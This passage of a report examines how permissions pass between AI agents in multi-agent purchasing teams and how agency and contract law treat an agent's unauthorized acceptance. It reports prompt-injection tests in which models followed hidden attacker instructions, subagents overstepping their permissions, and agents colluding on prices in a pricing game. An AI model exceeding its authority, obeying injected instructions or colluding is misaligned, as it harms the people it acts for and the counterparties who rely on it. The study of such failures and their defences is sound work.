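| Completed tasks, Qwen3.7 Plus | 94.9% | 93.0% | 65.6% |

These figures cover the peer networks as well as the trees. Across all models, checking against the original request reduced the share of completed tasks by 1.6 percentage points on average. Passing the rules down the chain almost eliminated unauthorized actions, but with Qwen it also blocked more than half of the calls the tasks required.

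The model that tightened the rules was given the subtask, the next agent's role and the rules so far, but not the user's request. It had to predict which tools agents further down would need, and nobody could undo a wrong prediction, because later agents could only tighten the rules. For example, the orchestrator might ask a subagent to "find the best offer for 200 chairs" and remove the ordering tool, which that job doesn't seem to need. If the subagent then passes the purchase to another agent, that agent can't buy the chairs, even though the manager permitted it.

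Current models have trouble choosing permissions for a subagent. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports the precision of the permissions that orchestrators gave their subagents. Precision falls when an orchestrator grants access that a subtask doesn't need. A mid-sized Qwen model scored 59.9% for tools and 35.4% for files. After training on step-by-step procedures that specified what each step required, it scored 73.3% and 59.5% and completed more tasks. The heavy losses in MasDrift may therefore shrink as models get better at choosing permissions.

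The check against the original request also has a weakness. When a rule called for the user's approval, there was no user to ask, so the test software approved every such request automatically. Most of the remaining unauthorized actions got through this way. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had refused every time, unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or less. The share of tasks completed also fell, by nearly six percentage points for the all-Sol teams and by no more than 1.1 for any other team. In practice, the results would depend heavily on how carefully the manager read the requests.

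### Credentials that can only narrow

Many security researchers nevertheless prefer permissions that are passed along with the work, usually as digital credentials that an agent can't forge. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Each credential records who holds it, for what purpose, which data and operations it covers, where the data may go, and how many more levels of delegation are allowed. An agent can issue a narrower credential to a subagent but never a wider one. Software outside the model checks the credential whenever an agent tries to move data.

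Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this on five office workflows, such as summarising a contract, with an attacker's instructions hidden in the material the agents read. Two openly available models tried to follow those instructions in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the software blocked every attempt. In another test with longer conversations, the rate of data leaks fell from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

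This result differs from MasDrift's, where passing permissions down the chain stopped so much useful work. The difference is probably because DelegateGuard didn't let a model choose the permissions. Templates written in advance specified what each workflow needed, and each workflow had only one legitimate destination for its data. Credentials that narrow at each step seem to work well when someone knows beforehand what each step requires. An orchestrator that plans as it goes often doesn't know that.

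DelegateGuard also depends on the first credential being right. If the template gives the orchestrator permission to sign service contracts, the system will enforce a permission that the manager never gave. Checking against the original request also depends on a correct starting point, but it requires a model to interpret the request each time.

Credentials do have an advantage when two companies deal with each other. The supplier can't see the manager's request or a check inside the buyer's software, but a signed credential could travel with the order and show what the agent may buy. Muruaga's design combines the remedies. The session's permissions are signed from the start and narrow at each handoff, but the agents don't hold the only copy, because separate software keeps the current state and consults it before every action.

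Permissions can also end while work is under way. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) treats this as a separate problem, since a permission that was valid when a task began may no longer be valid when an agent acts on it. In DelegateGuard, cancelling a credential also cancels every credential derived from it. If the manager calls off the chair purchase, a purchasing subagent that starts on its queued order an hour later won't be able to place it.

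An expiry time is a cruder safeguard, because an agent can do a lot in a few minutes. Tallam cites work by Parakhin (2026) that limits how many times an agent can use a credential before checking that it is still valid. These safeguards don't release the company from a promise that an agent has already made to the supplier. Whether the company is still bound by that promise depends on the supplier's position as well as the manager's.

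### When the approved action is not the one that runs

The manager asked to approve any service contract, so an agent should request approval before signing one. That creates another opportunity for the action to differ from what the permission covers.

The request might read "Approve the order for 200 chairs?" and omit the contract. The manager would then have approved an agent's description that didn't match what the software did. Or the manager might approve the right order at $28,000, but then the supplier changes the price and the purchasing subagent submits the new total under the old approval. An approval that covers a whole session, or every use of the ordering tool, would allow this.

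In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose that an approval count only if the agent could not have produced it and it is tied to exactly the action that runs. They examined ten systems for running agents and could measure how eight of them tie approvals to actions. In four of the eight, the action could change after the approval.

Payment law has dealt with a similar problem. European rules from 2018 tie the code that approves a remote payment to the amount and the payee, so a change to either makes the code invalid. In 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol for purchases by AI agents. It uses digitally signed records, called mandates, of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. Kodathala and colleagues count it among the designs that tie an approval to the details of a transaction.

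How tightly a mandate limits the agents depends on the terms it records. A mandate for 200 chairs from a named supplier at $28,000 would not cover the $32,000 deal. A mandate for "office furniture, up to $30,000" would let the agents choose the supplier, but if it recorded only the total, it might also allow $26,000 of chairs with a $4,000 service contract.

A signature also doesn't prove that the manager understood what the screen displayed. Kodathala and colleagues built a system in which software outside the agent's control writes the approval request from the exact tool call and will then run only that call. They tested it with 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when the agent wrote the description and 98% when the description came from the tool call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. No people took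 part, so it is uncertain how much the system would help a busy office manager.

### The permission to send a message

All these checks work on tool calls, which limits what they can do about promises. The negotiating subagent has permission to write to the supplier. When it writes "Agreed", it uses the same messaging tool and recipient as when it asked about delivery times, so a rule about which tools it may use must either allow both messages or block both.

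Tran-Truong and colleagues proved a related result about confidential data. If an agent may send messages to an outsider, no system that ignores the content of the messages can stop every leak to that outsider. An unauthorized promise gets through the same way. The company could have another program read each message before it goes out, but that program would have to recognise an acceptance however the agent worded it.

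A simpler option is to make acceptance a separate action. The company could set up a tool called "accept offer" that requires the price, the goods and any service contract, and check each use of it against the manager's request. The company would also have to tell the supplier that nothing else its agents write counts as acceptance, because otherwise the supplier could still take an emailed "Agreed" as acceptance.

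## When does an AI agent's word bind a person or company in law?

If the company refuses to pay for the chairs, the supplier will show a court the email that reads "Agreed". The company may reply that its software had no permission to accept the offer. Courts have long heard this argument about humans, because a company always has to act through somebody.

### How a company comes to owe something

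Company law usually puts a board of directors in charge. The directors decide by voting at a meeting or by written resolution, and one director generally can't commit the company alone. Boards make few contracts themselves. They appoint officers, such as a chief executive, who give managers the power to make purchases such as office chairs. Each of these officers and managers is a legal agent of the company.

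The standard American summary of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts often follow although it isn't a statute. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, shows that another person, the agent, is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

A legal agent has actual authority to do something if, when doing it, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the agent to do it. If the office manager had given the instructions for the chair purchase to a human buyer, the buyer would have had no actual authority to accept the $32,000 deal.

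The company might still have to honour it, because of apparent authority. This requires the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer has authority, because of something the company said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority also requires a reasonable belief traceable to the principal, but the belief must be the legal agent's rather than the third party's.

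The leading English case is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A property company's board let one director, Kapoor, act as managing director without ever appointing him to the post. Kapoor hired a firm of architects, and when the company refused to pay their fees, the Court of Appeal ordered it to pay. Lord Justice Diplock explained that the outsider must have relied on a representation of authority made by people with actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in the matter concerned. The board had made that representation by letting Kapoor act as managing director. Kapoor could not have made it himself, because people cannot give themselves authority by claiming to have it.

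Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, when a principal withdraws a permission, the legal agent's actual authority ends only once the agent has notice. Apparent authority continues as long as the third party can reasonably believe that nothing has changed. In the earlier example, a company lowered its buying agent's limit for server hardware during a negotiation. A human buyer in that agent's place who hadn't heard of the change would still have had actual authority at the old limit. Even a buyer who had heard of it could have bound the company if the company had given the seller reason to believe that the higher limit still applied.

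Another rule concerns a company's internal procedures. In *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), a company borrowed money on a bond that carried its seal and two directors' signatures. Its deed of settlement, which outsiders could read, allowed the directors to borrow only what the shareholders had authorized by resolution. The company argued that the shareholders had passed no adequate resolution. The court held that the bank could assume they had passed one, since it had no way to check what happened at the company's meetings.

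The supplier also can't see whether the manager approved the service contract. But the bank had a sealed bond from the directors, who were the right people to issue one, and lacked only proof of an internal step. Under *Turquand*, an outsider doesn't have to check such steps. The rule doesn't give authority to somebody who would have had none even if the company had followed every procedure. An outsider who knows the step is missing, or has good reason to suspect it, can't rely on the rule.

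The company can also approve a deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes it as the principal's one-sided expression of assent to an earlier unauthorized act. It binds the principal as if the legal agent had been authorized at the time. If the manager approved the $32,000 deal on Friday, the company would count as having accepted on Monday, when "Agreed" went out.

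Ratification has to cover the whole transaction, so the company couldn't ratify the purchase of the chairs and reject the service contract. The person ratifying must also know the important facts. If the orchestrator reported only that it had found 200 chairs for $28,000 and the manager replied "great", the reply would not ratify a service contract the manager didn't know about.

### When one legal agent appoints another

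In law, unlike in AI products, a subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the agent's job. According to the American Law Institute, the legal agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The subagent is also an agent of the original principal, and so owes that principal duties directly, including a duty to stay within actual authority.

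An AI subagent takes its instructions from the orchestrator and may never see anything the office manager wrote. A human subagent would owe duties to the company even if all instructions came through an intermediary.

The law also departs from the narrowing rule of computer security, under which delegation can never widen a permission. Suppose a purchasing director has power to instruct junior buyers and tells one of them to get 200 chairs at a good price, but forgets to mention the limit. Because the director speaks for the company, the junior buyer could reasonably believe that $32,000 is acceptable. A court might well find that the buyer had actual authority to spend that much, although nobody at the top intended it. Leaving out the limit can therefore enlarge what the junior buyer is entitled to do, whereas in a computer system it would be an error that the software should correct.

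### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an agency relationship requires two persons, and "any person" has the capacity to act as a legal agent. A computer program is not a person, so it cannot be a legal agent, and the official comments describe programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

A program can't consent to a relationship in the legal sense, and it is unclear what it would mean for one to hold a reasonable belief about what the company wants. An AI agent may output text that reads like such a belief, but the law has no settled way of assessing it.

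Apparent authority requires conduct by the principal as well as belief by the supplier, so it is harder to transfer to AI agents than it looks. The negotiating subagent's statement that it can accept offers does not establish apparent authority by itself, and neither does a message from the orchestrator vouching for the subagent. Under Diplock's test, the representation has to come from people who actually manage the company's business or the relevant part of it, and no AI agent on the team meets that description.

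A company's own conduct may be enough to bind it, such as setting up an AI system, giving it a company email address and letting it negotiate with suppliers. If a company did the same for a new employee and called the employee "head of procurement", suppliers could reasonably assume the employee had the usual powers of that job. Whether they may assume as much about software depends on what the company told them and on what is normal in the trade. If most buying software only collects quotes, a supplier has less reason to treat the system's "Agreed" as final.

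Ratification has a similar problem. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a lawsuit over an unlawful text message sent by a marketing firm. The court held that the defendants could not ratify the message if the firm was not acting as their agent. Read strictly, that reasoning would prevent a company from ratifying anything its software did. The manager could accept the supplier's offer afresh, but the contract would then begin on Friday rather than Monday, and the supplier might have withdrawn the offer by then.

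A human who claims authority they don't have can be personally liable for the supplier's loss. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so if the company isn't bound, the supplier has to find a person who can be held liable instead.

The American Law Institute's rule on estoppel may help here, because it doesn't require the principal to have represented that anyone had authority. A person can be liable to an outsider who justifiably believed that a transaction was on that person's account and was harmed by relying on that belief. The person must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. If an employee read "Agreed" in the logs, realised that the supplier was about to manufacture the chairs, and did nothing, the supplier would have a good argument that the company is liable. If only the budget subagent had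 registered this information, the outcome is less clear, because it depends on whether the law attributes what software has registered to the company.

### Treating the system as a tool

One reply to these difficulties is that agency law is unnecessary. If AI agents are instruments, "Agreed" is the company's own message, like a letter from its printer. The supplier then has to prove only that the company used the software to deal with suppliers and that a reasonable supplier would read the message as acceptance. It doesn't have to prove that the negotiating subagent had authority.

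Treating every output as the company's own words suits a team of agents, because how the agents divide the work does not matter to the supplier. It can be harsh on the company, however. Agency law lets a principal disown an act that was outside both actual and apparent authority, but a company that takes this approach does not have that defence. It has to rely on contract law instead, for example by showing that the supplier knew the message was a mistake.

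The comparison with a printer is also weaker for a system that chooses what to write. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers an AI agent instructed to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. He asks what limits are implicit in that instruction and whether the agent may delegate parts of the task, questions that don't arise with a printer. Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems of authority, loyalty and unequal information. He is less confident in its usual remedies, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on systems that act very quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

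### Adapting agency law

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, objects that the user isn't the only party directing an AI agent. The companies that design and sell it, which Lee calls shadow principals, have a lasting and partly hidden influence on what it does, even while it acts in the user's name. Existing agency law can't adequately deal with them, and Lee proposes adapting its tools rather than abandoning them.

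In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that the law is designed for one principal and one legal agent, while an AI agent's behaviour depends on the firm that trained the model, the firm that runs it, the product's developer and the user. They also doubt that an AI agent can fulfil a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Liability doesn't deter an AI agent, since it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

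These are serious objections to relying on an AI agent as one would on a lawyer or a broker. They matter less to the chair supplier, who wants to know whether the buyer has to pay, not whether the software was loyal to the buyer or which developer's instructions shaped its answer. Those questions matter later, if the buyer has to pay and wants to recover the money from the software's developer.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same argument, shows that the roles also depend on who offers the service. If a customer tells an airline's own AI agent to book a flight, the customer is the third party and the airline is dealing through its software. If an author hires LitAI, a hypothetical literary agency whose software pitches books to publishers, LitAI is the author's legal agent. The software isn't LitAI's legal subagent, because it can't be personally liable to the author and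 can't reliably put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's instructions.

Likewise, if the company buying the chairs runs the team itself, no legal agent stands between the office manager and the supplier. If a procurement firm offers the team as a service, that firm can be the company's legal agent, with actual and apparent authority in the ordinary way. The supplier could also have a claim against the firm if the firm exceeded its authority.

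Agency law could also guide engineers without governing the software directly. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They would enforce limits on authority partly through application programming interfaces, the controlled channels through which one program asks another to do something, such as the "accept offer" tool. They also want developers to train models to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which they say computer science has neglected. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists also pay little attention to third parties, who are central to agency law. Better engineering would reduce unauthorized promises, but courts would still need a rule for those that agents make anyway.

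### Statutes for automated contracts

Legislators dealt with part of this problem before large language models existed. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. The name is misleading, because the act treats it as a tool, not a legal agent.

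Under Section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or what terms resulted. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The act therefore covers the chair purchase whether the supplier uses a salesperson or software. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

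Under the section, a contract can exist even if no human at the company read the offer. Other law still determines whether the parties' messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance, and what the terms are. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule on electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

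None of these provisions mentions a team. Section 14 does not require a court to decide whether the company has one electronic agent or four, because either way the company used automated means. The act also has no rule for a case where one program accepts while another objects out of the supplier's sight. On an ordinary reading, the exchange with the supplier determines whether the company is bound.

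The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. A party can't escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

Under a further rule, the other side can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew that or should have known. If the negotiating subagent agreed to pay $28,000 per chair, the supplier could hardly hold the company to it. The rule would not cover a $2,000 overrun on a plausible order, because a supplier would see nothing odd about it.

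A model law is a template for legislatures and has no force of its own. Its rules would apply to the chairs only if the country or state whose law governs the contract had enacted them.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered what a company owes when its software gives a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it didn't grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused him the reduction.

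Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

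Desai and Riedl mention the case as one in which software promised a price that the airline didn't want to offer. But the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate and that Moffatt had relied on it to his cost. It didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract, and it didn't need to consider apparent authority. Its small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

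A contract would normally entitle the chair supplier to the profit it expected from the sale. A claim for misleading information would usually cover only what the supplier lost by relying on the information, such as the cost of starting production.

### Amazon v Perplexity

A larger case concerned who is acting when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate. Amazon told Perplexity that its products were not allowed to access the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorized computer access. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.

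Both companies accepted that the assistant acted on Amazon's website, but they disagreed about who was responsible. Amazon attributed the assistant's actions to Perplexity, whose servers directed it. Perplexity attributed them to the user and argued that the assistant was software with no intent of its own. This resembles the dispute about shadow principals, with Perplexity, the developer, denying that it is one.

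On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* and cancelled the injunction. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" for the purposes of the federal statute, and said the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity's screenshots and instructions did not by themselves amount to access, although the judges left open whether the answer might differ for a developer with more control.

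The Ninth Circuit's decision gives some support to the view that an AI agent's "Agreed" is likewise the user's word. But the court was interpreting anti-hacking statutes, and it read any ambiguity against liability because those statutes also create crimes. It said it was not establishing a general regime for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. No one had asked it whether a user must pay for something the assistant bought by mistake. It decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and sent the case back to the district court.

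Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The August ruling had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and the dispute has since moved towards contract law. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint, in which it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and was telling shoppers that access by an unauthorized AI agent broke the conditions they had accepted. A counterparty can therefore set its own rules for dealing with AI agents. The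 chair supplier, for example, could state in its terms that it accepts orders only from humans.

### If the supplier knows nothing of the limits

Suppose the supplier has had no warning about who may accept or how much the team may spend. It sent one offer, for chairs and a service contract at $32,000, and received "Agreed" from the company's email address.

A court would first have to interpret the word "Agreed". A one-word reply to a complete offer normally accepts all of it. If the last few messages had been only about the price of each chair, the supplier would have a weaker case that "Agreed" also covered the service contract.

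If the message is an acceptance, the supplier can't rely on actual authority, because the deal goes beyond the manager's instructions. The supplier has two better arguments. The first is that the company used the software to negotiate, so the message was the company's own. In most of the United States, the supplier can cite section 14 to show that no human had to read the terms. The second, by analogy with apparent authority, is that the company put the system in a position where suppliers would expect it to be able to buy furniture.

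The company would probably lose. The budget subagent's objection makes no difference, because the supplier never saw it. It also doesn't matter that the purchasing subagent placed no order, because once the contract exists, failing to carry it out is a breach by the company.

The company's best hope is to point to the surrounding facts. For example, if it had only ever used the system to ask for quotes, and had always sent a signed purchase order to buy, a supplier who knew that would have less reason to rely on an email.

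### If only the purchasing subagent may accept

Now suppose the company has told the supplier in writing that only its purchasing subagent may accept offers. The supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the negotiating subagent has that power, so apparent authority fails. Estoppel also fails, because the supplier's reliance would not be justified. The rule in *Turquand* doesn't protect an outsider who knows about the restriction. The result is the same if the system is a tool, because a reasonable reader who had seen the notice would take "Agreed" to mean that the parties had settled the price and that an acceptance might follow. Under the UNCITRAL model law, the notice could count as a procedure for attribution if the supplier had agreed to it.

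The company is therefore probably not bound on Monday. It could become bound later, for instance if it received the chairs, understood what had happened and kept them.

In other respects, the notice would protect the company less than it might expect, because it names who may accept but not how much that agent may spend. If the purchasing subagent itself had accepted the $32,000 deal, the supplier would have had the company's written statement that this was the right agent. The manager's limit would then be an internal company matter.

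The supplier must also be able to tell the agents apart. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, every agent has the same tools, so all four might write from one address. A notice about "the purchasing subagent" is useful only if the supplier can recognize that subagent's acceptances, for example by an order number that the other agents can't generate.

A harder case arises when the negotiating subagent writes, "Our purchasing agent has accepted." In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), a bank manager had no power to approve a loan, and the customer knew this. The English Court of Appeal held that the manager nevertheless had apparent authority to tell the customer that head office had approved it. By analogy, a company that lets the negotiating subagent handle all its correspondence might be bound by a false report of acceptance. A careful company would therefore say in its notice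 that an acceptance counts only if it comes directly from the purchasing subagent.

### Where American and English law could differ

Courts in both countries would probably reach the same result in the two main versions of the chair case, though they could differ on the details.

| Issue | American law | English law |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts made by software | Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in every state but New York, and the federal E-SIGN Act | Ordinary contract principles, with no equivalent of section 14 |
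| Apparent authority | A reasonable belief traceable to the principal; harm from reliance matters to the separate rule on estoppel | A form of estoppel, so the supplier must have relied on the representation |
| Withdrawal before ratification | The supplier can withdraw until the company ratifies | Ratification can defeat an earlier withdrawal |
| Form of the contract | A sale of goods for $500 or more generally needs a signed record | A sale of goods needs no writing |

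The lack of a statute in England is probably the least important of these differences. English judges have long held businesses to what their machines do. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that a car park owner made an offer by holding out a ticket machine as ready to take money. A negotiating subagent has much more freedom than a ticket machine, but the company has put it to work in a similar way.

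The rule on withdrawal could decide the outcome if the supplier finds a better customer and withdraws on Wednesday, and the manager approves the deal on Friday. Under the American rule, the supplier is not bound. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), however, the English Court of Appeal held that a company's later ratification took effect from the time of the unauthorized acceptance, which made the withdrawal ineffective. An English supplier might therefore be bound even though the company was still free to reject the deal on Wednesday. The supplier could answer that *Bolton* concerned a human agent, and that a company can't ratify the act of a tool.

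Where the law requires a signed record, an American court would have to decide whether a name at the foot of the negotiating subagent's email is the company's signature. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act accepts almost any electronic mark as a signature if a person adopted it intending to sign. The commentary on section 14 suggests that the intent to make a contract can come from setting up and using the system. If the intent to sign can come from the same acts, an automatic signature block may be enough. The company could object that it gave the subagent the block for ordinary correspondence and had a separate procedure for signing contracts.

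## When do agents' matching answers amount to an agreement between them?

The law can hold the company to a deal whether or not its agents agreed with one another. The office manager might still want to know whether they did, for instance before ratifying it. Suppose the budget subagent had raised no objection, and all three subagents had reported "accept the offer" to the orchestrator. The manager could see this as an agreement among them or as three separate answers that happen to match.

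Agents often give the same answer without having agreed on anything. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work in a shared code project) "mvp-game-loop" without agreeing to. In a fiction workshop where nobody had suggested a subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, the software around them and the underlying model, so when these are alike, the agents tend to act alike, even with a huge range of options.

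Matching answers are good evidence of an agreement only if they would be unlikely without one. If each agent has a 60% chance of choosing "mvp-game-loop" by itself, as 18 out of 30 suggests, three agents will all choose it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) without communicating. A coincidental match is even more likely when the only options are "accept" and "reject".

Letting the agents talk doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic asked each agent in a group that could communicate to create something impressive. Over half built one of the same two kinds of program and ran into similar failures. In repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do better together if they cooperate, agents that could talk all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

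The philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference between matching actions and joint action with two cases in which people scattered across a park all run to the same shelter. In the first, they run because it has started to rain. In the second, they are dancers performing an outdoor ballet. Their movements could be identical, so something else must make the second case a joint action. Searle and fellow philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman have given competing accounts of what that is. They wrote about people, and it is an open question whether an AI agent can intend anything in their sense. But much of what they describe would also show in how agents write and respond to one another.

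### What the parties owe one another

In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) imagines that Sue and Jack happen to be walking side by side on a road. Each may want to keep walking next to the other, but they aren't yet walking together, because each may not know what the other wants. Gilbert argues that this would still be true if both wishes were completely out in the open. If Jack drew ahead, Sue might wish he would slow down, but she would have no right to complain. If they were out on a walk together, she could call after him impatiently, and both would understand that she was entitled to.

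A short exchange is enough to create this entitlement. Jack asks Sue whether he may join her, and she says she would like the company. Each has now openly expressed readiness to pursue the goal with the other, and once both have done so, both are committed. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, calls the result a joint commitment. The parties become bound at the same moment, each on condition that the others are, and none of them can end the commitment alone unless they have an understanding to the contrary. In an exchange of promises, by contrast, each person binds only themselves. Gilbert argues in *Joint Commitment* that the everyday idea of an agreement has a joint commitment at its core.

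To satisfy this account, each agent in a team would have to express its readiness to the others and be able to tell that they had all done the same. The messages would have to reach every agent's context window and remain there when the software shortens older material. An agent that later wanted to drop out would need the others' consent, and they could demand that it carry on. Neither the three subagents that reported "accept" to the orchestrator nor the 18 agents with the same branch name did any of this. If one of the 18 had renamed its branch, the other 17 would have had no grounds for complaint.

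People can also reach agreement less directly, by openly expressing readiness to be bound, within limits, by whatever one of them decides. An orchestrator could commit its whole team this way if the subagents had first accepted its decisions as binding on them all. Usually, though, a subagent is created with a task already assigned. Carrying out the task is weak evidence of readiness, since the subagent never had a chance to express or withhold it.

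In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman objects that people can act together without owing one another anything. He asks what people who commit torture together could owe each other, or what someone could owe a person who coerced or deceived them into taking part. He also imagines admirers of Ayn Rand, a novelist who championed self-interest, who could play together in a string quartet even though they insist that they have no obligations to each other.

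Gilbert replies to the immoral cases that these obligations aren't moral ones. To say that Jack owes Sue an action means that Sue has the standing to demand it. Partners in crime can have that standing even though they shouldn't use it. Gilbert also allows that people may understand from the start that either can leave at will, like two acquaintances who walk up Fifth Avenue together for as long as it suits them both. This accounts for a player who walks out of the quartet, but it fits less well with players who deny owing each other anything even in the middle of a piece.

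A team of agents might, like that quartet, coordinate well without tending to hold one another to anything. For some purposes that coordination would be enough, but it would matter to the office manager if the purchasing subagent could drop out without telling the others and none of them treated this as a breach.

### Plans that fit together

Bratman starts with how one person plans. Someone who plans to visit Boston next month has to work out how to get there and rule out a trip to Paris on the same dates. Bratman argues that joint action can grow out of the same kind of planning when people's intentions are connected in the right way. His example is two people who share an intention to travel to Boston.

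| Condition | On the trip to Boston | In the chair purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends the joint activity | Each intends that the two of them travel there | Each agent aims at the team's purchase as well as its own part in it |
| The intentions interlock | Each intends that the other come by choice, not in the trunk of the car | No agent tries to get the chairs ordered by going around another |
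| The detailed plans mesh | Each intends that their bookings fit together and responds to what the other does | The negotiating subagent seeks a delivery date that suits the purchasing subagent |
| Each intention depends on the other's | Each will stay with the plan if, and only if, the other does | If the budget subagent withdraws, the others reconsider |
| All this is in the open | Each can find out what the other intends | The agents can read one another's goals and plans |

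Bratman's account of shared intention requires the parties to intend that their plans mesh, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that he doesn't explicitly require the plans to mesh. Two agents that have chosen conflicting delivery dates can therefore still share an intention if both are trying to resolve the conflict, while dates that happen to fit may not be enough for a shared intention.

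People can also respond closely to each other without sharing an intention. Strangers on a crowded sidewalk adjust to avoid collisions, but they aren't walking together. In a version of Anthropic's pricing game with no direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion. Each agent was reacting to the others' prices, but it could do that with no aim except its own profit. On Bratman's account, a shared intention would also require each agent to aim at the joint result, partly by way of the others' intention to bring it about.

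A common objection to this approach is that people can intend only what they control, and no one person controls what "we" do. Bratman answers that if each person's intention depends on the other's, each can be confident that the other will continue as long as they do, and can therefore rightly think that the outcome depends on their own decision. This confidence needs some basis, such as the list of agents and their latest tasks in OpenAI's multi-agent mode, and a subagent that sees only its own assignment has almost none.

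Bratman presents his five conditions as sufficient for a shared intention and leaves open whether they are necessary. Meeting all five would be a strong reason to say that a team was acting together, but a team that failed one might still be acting together in another way.

### Thinking of one's own part as "ours"

In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, Searle (2010) rejects any attempt to build joint action out of individual intentions. He regards "we intend" as a basic kind of intention that can't be analysed into a set of "I intend"s, even if beliefs about what the others intend are added. But this intention still exists only in individual minds, since he thinks society consists of individuals and has no group mind. A football player with such an intention might say that he is blocking an opponent as part of "our" executing a pass play.

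For a team of agents, this would mean that the budget subagent sees adding up the price as part of "our" buying chairs, and that the other agents see their own work the same way. Developers can easily get agents to describe their work like this by putting the wording in their instructions, but it is much harder to show that the descriptions express intentions. Ludwig (2007) reports in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* that Searle holds that a mental state must be conscious or able to produce a conscious state. On that view, no log of messages could settle whether an AI agent has a we-intention.

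In one objection to Searle's account, Ludwig describes three inmates of separate institutions. Each happens to dream that an angel has assigned them a part in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners they will never meet. All three escape, plant explosives at different points, and by coincidence set them off at about the same time. Each seems to have the intention Searle describes, but it is hard to accept that they intentionally destroyed the bridge together.

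Searle's essay comes closest to an answer when it sets a condition for any theory of the subject, which Ludwig also accepts. A person's intentions can't depend on whether that person is right about the world, so someone with no partners could still have a we-intention. This protects Searle's account as a description of each person's mind, but it also means that we-intentions alone don't show that people acted together. Ludwig doesn't consider the objection decisive.

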